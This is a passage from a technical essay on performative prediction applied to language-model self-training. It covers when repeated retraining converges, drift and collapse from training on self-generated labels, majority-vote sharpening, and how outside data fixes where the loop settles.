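The result also requires that averaging the predictions of two allowed models gives another allowed model. Networks of a fixed size generally do not meet this requirement. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result under squared error. In this result, the factor doubles, which cuts the largest allowed ε to a quarter, and the networks converge only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The neighbourhood shrinks as the networks better approximate the ideal predictions.

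One experiment tested whether retraining converges using credit data and a small two-layer network. The simulation replaced some of an applicant's features with another person's, and the probability of replacement rose with the predicted risk. In theory, retraining is guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood when the minimum replacement probability is above about 0.67, because the model then has less influence over who changes. Retraining settled when the minimum was 0.7 or 0.9, consistent with the theory. The guarantee doesn't cover the two lower values tested, 0.1 and 0.4.

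### Reusing data from earlier rounds

RRM discards all data except the latest. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that its guaranteed convergence rate cannot be improved, because on some problems that meet the original conditions it converges no faster than εβ/γ per round. They then study retraining on weighted combinations of data from several rounds. This does not change the stable points, because at a stable point every round's data are the same.

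Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, in the setting based on predictions, averaging the last two rounds can make retraining converge when RRM does not. RRM alone requires a factor below 1, but with averaging that factor can be as high as about 1.155 if the model barely shifts the distribution of inputs. In the original setting, they prove that no combination of past data can guarantee a factor below εβ/(2γ). In their credit simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, and longer windows added smaller gains.

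Averaging data across rounds seems to help when RRM overshoots in alternating directions, because the errors partly cancel, but it may not help otherwise. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 − θ, so that a higher forecast lowers the outcome. Starting from 0, RRM gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps alternating. If each refit instead uses the average of the last two rounds, the sequence is 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, 0.56 and so on, which converges to 0.5.

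Now let the outcome be 1 + 0.9θ, so a higher forecast raises it. RRM approaches the stable point from one side, multiplying the distance by 0.9 each round. Averaging raises this factor to about 0.93 in the long run, which slows convergence. Self-generated labels usually agree with the model that produced them, so they are closer to this second case. Keeping old samples may therefore slow a self-training loop without helping it settle.

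### When the model decides which labels count

All these results assume that training uses data from the whole induced distribution. But a bank, for example, sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that such missing labels can break the guarantee even when the model does not change the distribution.

In the paper's example, a feature x is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the rest, and everyone would repay. The model estimates the chance of repayment from θx, with θ between 0 and some limit B, and the bank accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0. With complete data, the best model is θ = 0, because any larger θ underestimates the majority's chance of repayment. But a bank using any θ above 0 accepts only people with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining on their data raises θ to B, where it stays.

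The error in a single step is as large as the parameter range allows. Because the loss is strongly convex and the distribution is fixed, RRM on complete data would reach the right answer in one round. Retraining on accepted cases also leaves θ = 0 unchanged, since the bank then accepts everyone, but after any positive disturbance, however small, the next refit gives B.

The paper's remedy is to assume the worst about rejected cases. The developer supplies a range for each rejected person's chance of repayment, and each refit minimizes the worst-case loss over that range. If a single refit differs from a refit on complete data by at most κ, the models end up within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the true stable point, though the paper does not prove that they converge.

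In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 observations each, the cautious method came closer to the stable point than any alternative except full access to the labels. Khorsandi and colleagues' method of averaging over earlier rounds did almost exactly as well as training on the latest accepted cases. Older data from the same kind of accepted applicant don't make up for the missing labels.

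Confidence filtering in self-training has the same structure, because the model's confidence determines which prompts it trains on. It is worse than the bank's case in one respect, since the bank sees real outcomes for the people it accepts, while the model trains on its own answers to the prompts that pass the filter.

The filter can also violate the sensitivity condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.599 on each of a thousand similar prompts. A tiny update can bring all of them into the training data at once. If confidence varies widely across the pool, a small update moves only a few prompts over the threshold, and the data change gradually. Even then, the filter still excludes the prompts on which the model is unsure.

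The cautious method would need outside knowledge here too. In lending, the developer must know how quickly the chance of repayment varies between similar people, which cannot be estimated from the accepted cases alone. The paper shows how to estimate it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. A trainer could similarly get trusted answers for a random sample of the prompts the filter rejects.

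### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Suppose that retraining does converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and the map is ε-sensitive, every stable point and every performative optimum satisfy

‖θₚₒ − θₚₛ‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss of a fixed model can change per unit of change in the data.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable point and the optimum, and suppose that the developer moves from the first to the second. If the data stayed fixed, the loss would rise by at least (γ/2)d², because the stable point minimizes the loss on its own data. But the move also shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_z εd. The optimum cannot have a higher performative risk than the stable point, so (γ/2)d² ≤ L_z εd. Dividing by (γ/2)d gives d ≤ 2L_z ε/γ. For the coin, with θ between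 0 and 1, L_z is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.08.

The bound seems to say that stable points are nearly optimal when feedback is weak. Yet Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model, and retraining converges to it. A model θ induces a single data point, z = εθ, and the loss is

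ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Each refit multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so RRM converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk, (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient is negative, so the risk is highest at 0.

Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, with θ between −10 and 10. Starting from θ = 10, successive refits give 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2. The performative risk rises from −25 to −14.1, −7.9 and −4.4, and approaches 0. Each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but the data then shift in response, which raises the loss by more than the refit lowered it.

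The example is consistent with the bound because L_z depends on the range of allowed parameters. The loss of a model changes by β|θ| per unit of change in z, so L_z is 10 here and the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15. The two optima, at −10 and 10, are 10 away from the stable point at 0. The bound therefore holds, but it is uninformative because no allowed model is more than 10 away from 0. Widening the range to ±20 would double both the bound and the distance. More generally, the bound in this example becomes uninformative once ε exceeds γ/(2β), the same threshold at which 0 changes from the best model to the worst.

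Weak feedback therefore guarantees a good stable point only if the loss is not too sensitive to the data. Miller and colleagues show that, under an extra condition on the distribution map, the performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β). Convexity makes the optimum easier to find but does not bring the stable point close to it.

In another of their examples, the outcome has a fixed mean, say 10, and a standard deviation of εθ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The performative risk is convex for every ε. A refit always returns the mean, so RRM settles at θ = 10 after one round. With ε = 1, the performative risk is 50 at θ = 10 but 25 at the optimum, θ = 5, because a lower θ makes the outcomes less noisy. In a third example, the average outcome always equals the forecast, so every model is stable, whatever its performative risk.

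The difference also appears in the less artificial credit simulation, which Miller and colleagues ran with a feedback strength of 0.0001, below the γ/(2β) limit. Two methods that search for the optimum produced significantly more accurate classifiers than two forms of stochastic gradient descent that search for a stable point. The better of the two optimum-seeking methods first deploys randomly chosen models to estimate how the data respond, then minimizes the performative risk under that estimate.

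In label-free self-training, the trainer could skip the first stage, because the labelling rule already gives the distribution map. But the second stage would be a mistake, because with sampled labels and the log loss it would make the model completely confident, whether or not its answers are correct.

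## Which models are stable when the model supplies every label?

When every label is an answer sampled from the current model, every model is performatively stable, however good or bad its answers are. Retraining doesn't pull the model toward any particular stable model, so even a slight departure from this ideal case, such as using a limited number of samples or a vote instead of a single sample, can determine where repeated retraining leads.

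### Sampled labels leave the model unchanged

For one prompt, let π be the current model's distribution over answers and π′ that of a candidate to replace it. If the trainer samples unlimited labels from π, the candidate's expected log loss is

E[−log π′(y)] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ π′).

H(π) is the entropy of the current model and does not depend on the candidate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when π′ = π. The same holds for an average over many prompts. Hardt obtains this result as a special case of his mixture model, with no data from outside.

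The argument holds even for a small network or a non-convex loss, because the current model is always one of the candidates and so can attain the minimum. The equation doesn't include the correct answers, so training on its own labels reproduces the model whether it is right 90% of the time or 1%.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves a similar result for n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Here the model writes whole texts, so it supplies the contexts as well as the labels. A distribution over word pairs can come from such texts only if each word is as likely to come first in a pair as second. With unlimited text, every distribution that meets this condition is stable. For a vocabulary of ten words, these distributions form a region with 90 dimensions, one for each free probability in the model (nine for each of ten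 contexts). The region has over a million corners, each corresponding to a text that repeats one cycle of words forever.

### The edge of the convergence theorem

Under squared loss, the sensitivity in this case equals the threshold in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose a model gives the answer 1 probability θ and the answer 0 probability 1 − θ, and its loss on a label y is (y − θ)². A sampled label is 1 with probability θ, so changing θ by 0.1 changes 10% of the labels, each by 1. The sensitivity ε is therefore 1. As in the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold γ/β is also 1.

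The loop is exactly at the threshold, where the theorem guarantees only that refitting does not move two models further apart. Retraining still settles immediately, whichever model it starts from.

On the threshold, small biases accumulate, just as θ grew without limit under retraining when the outcome was 1 + θ. In self-training, suppose a faulty filter deletes 1% of the samples that give answer A, perhaps because they exceed a length limit, and none of the other samples. Each refit then multiplies the odds of A by 0.99, which halves them every 69 rounds. Retraining would counteract most of it below the threshold, but does not correct the bias here.

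### Sampling noise adds up

Real training uses a limited number of samples, so each refit also copies their random error. Gao and colleagues split the error after each round into the sampling error of the newest data and the error inherited from earlier rounds. If each refit multiplies the inherited error by 0.9 and every round adds the same amount of noise, the variance levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single round. With sampled labels, the factor is 1, so each refit passes on all the inherited error.

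Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of p, and the trainer refits that probability to n sampled labels. If K of them are this answer, the new probability is p′ = K/n. Its expected value is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how undecided the model is, from 0.25 at an even split to 0 at certainty. After the refit, its expected value is

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p).

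With 64 samples a round, this value halves about every 44 rounds. If a model starts with a probability of 0.6, the standard deviation of that probability is 0.06 after one round and 0.19 after ten.

Eventually all the samples in a round agree, and from then on the model gives only that answer. Because the expected probability of each answer never changes, the chance that the loop ends on a given answer equals the probability the model gave it at the start. A model that is right 60% of the time ends up always right in 60% of runs and always wrong in the other 40%. The average accuracy across runs stays at 60%, so it doesn't reveal the loss of variety within each run.

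Riis proves that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, which biologists use to describe how a gene variant spreads or dies out by chance. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) gives the same factor, 1 − 1/n, for any number of answers, but replaces p(1 − p) with the probability that two samples differ. Gilestro's simulations matched the formula to within 0.5%.

Rare answers are the most likely to disappear. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 53% chance of being absent from 64 samples. If it is absent, a model that exactly copies the sample frequencies can never produce it again. Riis illustrated this with a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction that predicted each word from the two before it. Over ten rounds of 120,000 generated tokens each, rare word sequences vanished and the model used shorter contexts more often, which made its text more generic.

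The same thing happens to continuous outcomes. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though its expected value stays the same from round to round. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink it. For instance, a 50% increase followed by a 50% decrease leaves 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves more generally that, if each model copies the frequencies in a fixed number of samples, the models stop changing after a finite number of rounds.

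### How far real networks drift

For a language model, n is the number of samples per prompt only if the model learns each prompt separately. Zhang and colleagues sampled one solution per programming problem. A model that memorized those samples perfectly would become certain of every answer after one round, because 1 − 1/n is 0 when n = 1. Real networks share parameters across prompts and usually stop training before they memorize everything, so the noise from many prompts can partly cancel.

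Networks also have their own biases. Gilestro found that two small sequence generators spread some probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator instead favoured its most common outputs. Trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty types of image to one within fifteen rounds.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Each was trained for five rounds only on text generated by its previous version, while a matched copy was trained on fresh human text. On held-out human text, the self-trained model's perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, was 2.13 times the matched copy's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Extra training alone can't explain the difference,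 because both copies received the same amount. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of finite samples and imperfect fitting, but it shows that real language models can change substantially when trained on their own text, even though a model in the ideal loop would not change.

Stability also depends on the random numbers used for sampling. *Break Step* (2026) points out that the usual analysis assumes fresh noise in every round. If the sampler replays the same random numbers each round, the error keeps the same sign and pushes the probability steadily in one direction. Even with fresh numbers each round, using the same draw for every request within a round removes most of the benefit of a large sample. In the paper's model, the variance for a rare token is then about a thousand times that of 2,100 independent samples.

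### Attracting and repelling points

A stable point is attracting if retraining brings a slightly disturbed model back to it, and repelling if retraining moves that model further away. With unlimited sampled labels, every point is neutral, because retraining does not move a disturbed model.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with both attracting and repelling points. A newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce an actual chance equal to the forecast. A forecast of 50% produces an actual chance of 47.6%, and repeated refits lower the forecast to 10%. A forecast of 70% produces 71.8%, and repeated refits raise it to 90%. The points at 10% and 90% therefore attract,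 and the point at 60% repels.

Sampling temperature has a similar effect on self-training. With two possible answers, sampling at a given temperature divides the log-odds by that temperature, so only a temperature of 1 leaves every probability unchanged. At a temperature of 0.8, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.62, 0.65 and 0.69 over three full refits, and approaches 1 with more. At 1.25, it becomes 0.58, 0.56 and 0.55, and approaches 0.5.

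An ℓ2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the prediction to the loss, also favours an even split. Hardt shows that under squared loss, a penalty of weight w divides each refitted prediction by 1 + w. If the model supplies every label and a prediction of zero means no preference, then

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ/(1 + w).

Even with w = 0.01, the prediction halves about every 70 rounds. Retraining with the log loss also converges to the model that minimizes the penalty. With a penalty of 0.005 times the squared log-odds, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.88 after one round and 0.86 after two, and eventually approaches 0.5. The penalty gives retraining a unique stable point, which it converges to from any starting model, but the model at that point has lost everything it had learned.

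### Majority votes

With two possible answers and three votes, an answer with probability p wins with probability

g(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A full refit to the vote winners under the log loss therefore changes p to g(p). If p starts at 0.6, the first three refits give 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803, and after six p is above 0.99. If p starts at 0.4, the first three give 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197, because the other answer is more likely to win the vote.

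The stable points are 0, ½ and 1. The slope of g, 6p(1 − p), determines how quickly small disturbances around each one grow or shrink. At ½ the slope is 1.5, so a small lead grows by half each round, and the probability rises from 0.51 to 0.515 to 0.5225. At 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so the model returns very quickly after a small disturbance. If its probability falls from 1 to 0.99, one refit raises it to 0.9997.

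The largest slope is also the sensitivity ε in the squared-loss example. Three votes raise it from 1 to 1.5, and 64 votes raise it to about 6.4. With 64 votes, a probability of 0.51 rises to roughly 0.56 in one round. Both sensitivities are above the theorem's threshold, and the guarantee of a unique stable point fails.

A similar formula covers three votes among any number of answers, again with random tie-breaks. For answer i,

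pᵢ′ = pᵢ(1 + pᵢ − S), where S = Σⱼ pⱼ².

S is the probability that two sampled answers agree. An answer's probability rises if it is above S and falls if it is below. The most common answer grows relative to every other answer, so unless there is an exact tie for first place, the loop converges to certainty in the answer that was most common at the start. An even split between several answers is also stable, in that training leaves it unchanged, but the loop moves away from it if the probabilities become slightly unequal.

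The second most common answer can gain probability at first and then lose it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40, the correct answer 0.35, and 25 other wrong answers 0.01 each. S starts at 0.285, which is below 0.35, so the correct answer gains at the expense of the rare ones. Over five full refits, its probability goes from 0.35 to 0.37, 0.39, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.31. A trainer who stopped after two refits would see accuracy improve, although the same procedure eventually eliminates the correct answer.

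The table summarizes what full refits do when there are two possible answers and unlimited data.

| Labelling and training | Even split | Certainty in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, temperature 1 | neutral | neutral |
| One sample, temperature 1, ℓ2 penalty | attracting | not stable |
| One sample, temperature above 1 | attracting | repelling |
| One sample, temperature below 1 | repelling | attracting |
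| Majority of three samples | repelling | attracting |

Selection can also remove structure from text without making it converge on one answer. Riis considers n-gram models that look several words ahead and publish only text whose continuations remain acceptable. If the models' own statistics determine what is acceptable, the stable texts are those in which looking ahead no longer helps, because the short context already contains all the useful information. In a computed example with five symbols, the extra structure that looking ahead could exploit fell almost to zero within 40 rounds.

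### The sharpening theorem

Majority-vote training usually relies on reinforcement learning, with many small updates. He and colleagues prove a theorem about this case for a single question. They describe the ideal update as a compromise between earning more reward and staying close to the current model:

maximize E[reward] − τ KL(π′ ‖ π),

where τ sets the cost of moving away. The best solution multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/τ), then rescales all probabilities so that they sum to one. The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/τ). If this factor is 2, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92.

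A real update covers only part of the distance to this ideal solution. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer nevertheless converges to 1 under two assumptions:

1. The majority answer is the same in every round.
2. Each update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to the ideal solution.

Sharpening has then reached its limit, and the final model gives only the answer that won the first vote, whether or not that answer is correct.

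The first assumption is reasonable when there are many votes, because the most likely answer nearly always wins and each update makes it more likely. It is less reasonable when there are few votes and the top two answers are almost equally likely. With eight votes, the number He and colleagues normally used, and a 55 to 45 split between two answers, the less likely answer wins 39% of the time. They checked the assumption with 1,024 votes on four mathematics problems. The majority answer never changed, and its share, initially 7% to 15%, rose to over 98% in 50 steps.

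The theorem in the body of the paper makes a weaker second assumption, that the majority answer's probability rises in every round. This isn't enough, since a probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.65, 0.675 and so on without ever passing 0.7. The proof in the appendix rules this out by using the fixed minimum share. The theorem's convergence rate, e^(−1/τ), applies only if every update reaches the ideal solution. At a rate of 1/2, such updates halve the remaining probability of other answers each round near the end, while updates that cover a tenth of the distance reduce it by only 5%.

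He and colleagues also conclude that the solutions leading to the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities. Their proof tracks only the total probability of that answer, so this conclusion also requires assuming that the updates do not favour some of those solutions over others.

The result also depends on penalizing movement away from the current model, which changes every round. If the trainer penalized movement away from the original model instead, the odds would be multiplied by e^(1/τ) only once. In the example, the probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 and stay there. When the penalty is weak, the choice of reference model hardly matters. He et al. tried a penalty weight of 0.005, for which the factor is e²⁰⁰, large enough to allow near-certainty even with a fixed reference model.

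For other intrinsic rewards, meaning those computed from the model's own outputs, He and colleagues give only a proof sketch, which covers rewards that are higher for responses to which the model already gives higher probability. For example, if the reward is the log probability of a response divided by its length, each ideal update raises the response's probability to a power above 1 and rescales, much like sampling at a lower temperature. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, the score that Zhao and colleagues used, because a response can score highly on it without being likely.

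*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) had already described self-training as sharpening, which it defined as any process that shifts a model towards responses it is more certain of. It treated self-training mainly as a way to save computation. A model may assign its highest probability to a good response that is hard to find by sampling, and training can make that response easier to produce. This helps only if the responses the model is most certain of are also the best.

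### Performative risk is average entropy

The equation for the log loss also gives the performative risk. A model judged on its own sampled labels is both the current model and the candidate, so the divergence is zero and only the entropy remains:

PR(θ) = E[H(πθ(· | x))], averaged over prompts x.

Entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the model is certain of one answer. The performatively optimal models are therefore those that are certain of one answer to every prompt. Ten questions with four possible answers each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and only one set is entirely correct. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four answers is just as stable, even though it has the highest performative risk.

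Under squared loss, the performative risk of the two-answer model is θ(1 − θ). Sampling noise multiplies the expected value of this quantity by 1 − 1/n each round, so finite-sample retraining lowers the expected performative risk even though no step is designed to do so. The same is true under log loss, because random changes in a probability lower the expected entropy.

When labels are sampled from the model, every model is stable, including the optimal ones. Stability and optimality usually conflict more than this. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasters scored by a rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. They prove that when forecasts do have influence, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not self-fulfilling. They also warn that a forecaster can have an incentive to bring about low-entropy outcomes, and this problem remains with sampled labels.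 In the bank example, the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90% have a better expected log score than the one of 60%, because their entropy is 0.33 nats instead of 0.67. The expected score is the same whether the chance of a bank run is 10% or 90%.

### Fine-tuning and entropy minimization

A trainer can use the same sampled answers in ways that have very different effects. For one prompt, the gradient of the performative risk has two parts:

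∇PR(θ) = −E[∇log πθ(y)] − E[log πθ(y) ∇log πθ(y)].

The first part describes how a change in the model affects its loss on the current labels, and the second describes how it changes the labels themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first part, which is always zero, because

E[∇log πθ(y)] = Σ πθ(y) ∇log πθ(y) = ∇ Σ πθ(y) = ∇1 = 0.

If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, a gradient step on a sampled label of A raises the log-odds of A by 0.4 times the learning rate. A step on a sampled label of B lowers them by 0.6 times the learning rate. The expected change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Individual batches still move the model, which produces the random drift described above.

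Minimizing entropy uses the second part. In the example, it raises the log-odds of A by about 0.097 times the learning rate, and the model moves towards certainty in A. If A's probability started at 0.4, the model would move towards certainty in B. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the learning part of the gradient is zero, so all the progress comes from steering.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without explicitly trying to predict future labels. Suppose the trainer rewards each sampled answer with its log probability and treats that reward as fixed. The expected update is then a gradient step that reduces the performative risk, because the gradient of the reward, which the trainer ignores, averages to zero. He et al. analyse this reward divided by the length of the response. Fine-tuning on the same samples with the log loss would instead leave the model unchanged on average.

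## How much outside data does it take to decide where the loop settles?

When a model supplies every label, retraining does not move it toward any particular distribution. But with unlimited samples drawn directly from the model, any fixed share of outside data above zero makes the loop converge to the outside distribution, and the size of the share determines only how long this takes. Hardt proves this as one case of a broader result about stable signals, which are influences on the data that do not depend on the model.

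### Retraining with a stable signal

Hardt's first example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, f*(x), and partly on the platform's own prediction, f(x), because the platform gives videos with high predictions more prominence. The average outcome is

E[y | x] = a f*(x) + b f(x),

where a is the strength of the outside signal, which must be above zero, and b is the strength of the feedback.

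Suppose the platform retrains with squared loss and an ℓ2 penalty of weight δ. Each refit then returns the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so

fₜ₊₁ = (a f* + b fₜ)/(1 + δ).

The predictions may also change how often each video appears in the data. This does not affect the best prediction for any one video, as long as every video still appears.

Setting fₜ₊₁ equal to fₜ gives the fixed point, a f*/(1 + δ − b). Each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point exactly when |b| < 1 + δ.

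With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the fixed point is f*. The predictions end up matching quality, even though the model influences the data nine times as much as quality does, because the quality signal pushes in the same direction every round while the influence of the first model's predictions shrinks by 10% each time.

With b = 2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt suggests a penalty of δ = 2b, which is 4 here and reduces the factor to 0.4. This penalty is meant to control feedback, whereas developers normally use one to prevent overfitting.

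### Why only the direction may survive

The penalty also changes where retraining settles. In the last example the fixed point is a f*/3, so with a = 0.3 every prediction ends up at a tenth of the video's quality. A platform that doesn't know a and b can't work out the true quality from its predictions, but it can still rank the videos correctly. This is what Hardt means by recovering the direction of the signal but not its size.

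In principle, three consecutive models reveal more. The second change in the predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the first, so we can calculate b and then the product a f*. This calculation assumes that each model fits unlimited data exactly.

Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and no feedback, while video B has a quality of 0.8 and b = 0.5. Without a penalty, A settles at a and B at 0.8a/0.5 = 1.6a, so the worse video ranks first.

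If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every refit instead of using a penalty. Let φ be the angle between the predictions and f*, treating both as vectors of length one. Hardt proves that for any positive a and any b that is not negative,

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(a + b))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2),

unless the first model points exactly away from f*. Each refit adds some of f* to the current direction, which turns it towards f*, and the rescaling removes the growth in size. If b is nine times a, the factor is 0.9, and a model that starts at a right angle to the signal is within about 11 degrees after 22 rounds. Stronger feedback slows convergence but never prevents it. The theorem does not cover negative feedback, where a high prediction lowers the outcome.

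### Mixing outside data into language-model training

Now let a share λ of a language model's training labels be its own samples, and let the rest come from a fixed source P*. A full refit copies the mixture, so πₜ₊₁ = λπₜ + (1 − λ)P*. Subtracting P* from both sides gives

πₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(πₜ − P*).

Each round multiplies the remaining error by λ. This is the platform's recursion with a = 1 − λ, b = λ and no penalty. Because a and b add up to one, the loop recovers P* itself, not just its direction.

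With 90% self-generated labels, the error falls tenfold in 22 rounds, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. If the outside source is always correct and the model initially assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.3, that probability passes one half in the fourth round and reaches 0.93 after 22 rounds.

A penalty shrinks the predictions more when outside data are scarce. Under squared loss, the fixed point becomes (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + δ) times P*. A penalty of δ = 0.1 shrinks the predictions by 9% if all the labels come from outside (λ = 0), but by half if only 10% do (λ = 0.9).

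The outside share can also decline over time. Hardt proves that the error still vanishes if the outside shares across all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/(t + 1). Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, and more than half of the initial error remains however many rounds are run.

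### Keeping all past data

These calculations assume that each round's data replace the last. Suppose instead that the trainer keeps everything in one pool, and that each round adds r outside labels and g self-generated ones, with the same mix of prompts. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its own samples changes nothing. Only the new outside labels move the next model. If the enlarged pool has N labels, then

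πₜ₊₁ − P* = (1 − r/N)(πₜ − P*).

As the pool grows, each new batch makes up a smaller share of it. By the thousandth round, a batch that is 10% outside data adds outside labels equal to about 0.01% of the pool. Hardt shows that the error falls as t^(−r/(r + g)), which is t^(−0.1) for a 10% outside share. At that rate, t must grow by a factor of ten billion for the error to fall to a tenth of its value.

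| Outside share of each batch | Rounds for a tenfold fall, old data discarded | Growth in the number of rounds for a tenfold fall, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100 times |
| 10% | 22 | 10 billion times |
| 1% | 230 | 10¹⁰⁰ times |

Larger batches reduce the number of rounds needed but not the amount of data. If the pool doubles every round and each new batch is 10% outside data, the error falls tenfold in 45 rounds, by which time the pool is about 35 trillion times its original size.

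In self-training, the trainer knows which labels the model produced, so it can discard the old ones and keep all the outside labels. Suppose each round trains on nine newly generated labels for every new outside label, plus all earlier outside labels. The outside share then rises from 10% to 18%, 25% and so on, and the error falls tenfold in seven rounds. With unlimited outside labels for every prompt, training on them alone would reach P* in one round. Self-generated labels are therefore useful only when outside labels are too few or don't cover every prompt.

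### The dispute over model collapse

Keeping old data looks like a bad idea in these calculations. Researchers recommended it in 2024 as a way to prevent model collapse, but they were studying a different error.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then repeatedly on text generated by its latest version. Its perplexity on real text started at 34 and worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly, although those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five.

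Shumailov and colleagues mainly blamed finite samples, a source of error that disappears with unlimited data. Their labelling rule probably contributed too. They generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model, and training on such text changes the model even with unlimited data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data normally add to old data rather than replace them. They analysed linear regression in which the first dataset is real and each later one takes its labels from the latest model. The expected squared error after n rounds is n times that of the first model if each dataset replaces the last, but at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times that if the datasets accumulate. The error stays bounded because the labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data accumulated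 by then, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first round's, and these contributions have a finite sum.

They also trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test loss rose when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data and added the new data.

With unlimited data, neither of these loops would change the model. The first model learns only from real data, so it would match P* exactly, and its samples would reproduce P*. Results such as Hardt's describe how an existing error disappears when every fit is exact, but they omit the new error that each finite sample adds. Accumulation limits that new error, but without fresh outside data it doesn't remove an error that the first model already had.

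Turgeman and Tirer include both effects in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). They repeatedly estimate a normal distribution from a pool that grows with fresh real samples and samples from the latest estimate. They prove that the estimates converge to the true distribution under the same condition on outside shares that Hardt found for a pool.

With batches of constant size, the squared error of the estimated mean falls as 1/N, the usual rate for N real samples, when less than half of each batch is self-generated. When the self-generated share λ is above half, the squared error falls only as N^(−2(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.9, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and reducing the error itself tenfold takes ten billion times as much, the same factor as in the calculation without sampling noise. With no fresh data, the squared error stays between one and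 two times its initial value.

In a simulation with 90% generated data, the squared error rose by 25% before it began to fall. When Turgeman and Tirer trained an image generator in the same way, it improved more slowly with a larger share of generated data. When the share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theory does not predict.

Part of the dispute was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round, which a user would notice, and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because they used the word for errors that grow without limit.

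Accumulation also fails for some models and training budgets. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions that a standard method learns correctly from real data, but the method collapses rapidly on them when generated data accumulate. In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size subset, and test loss slowly rose.

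Some of the fast collapse seen in experiments may come from the sampling software. *Break Step* retrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own text for three rounds. When every request reused the same random numbers in every round, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed above 0.99.

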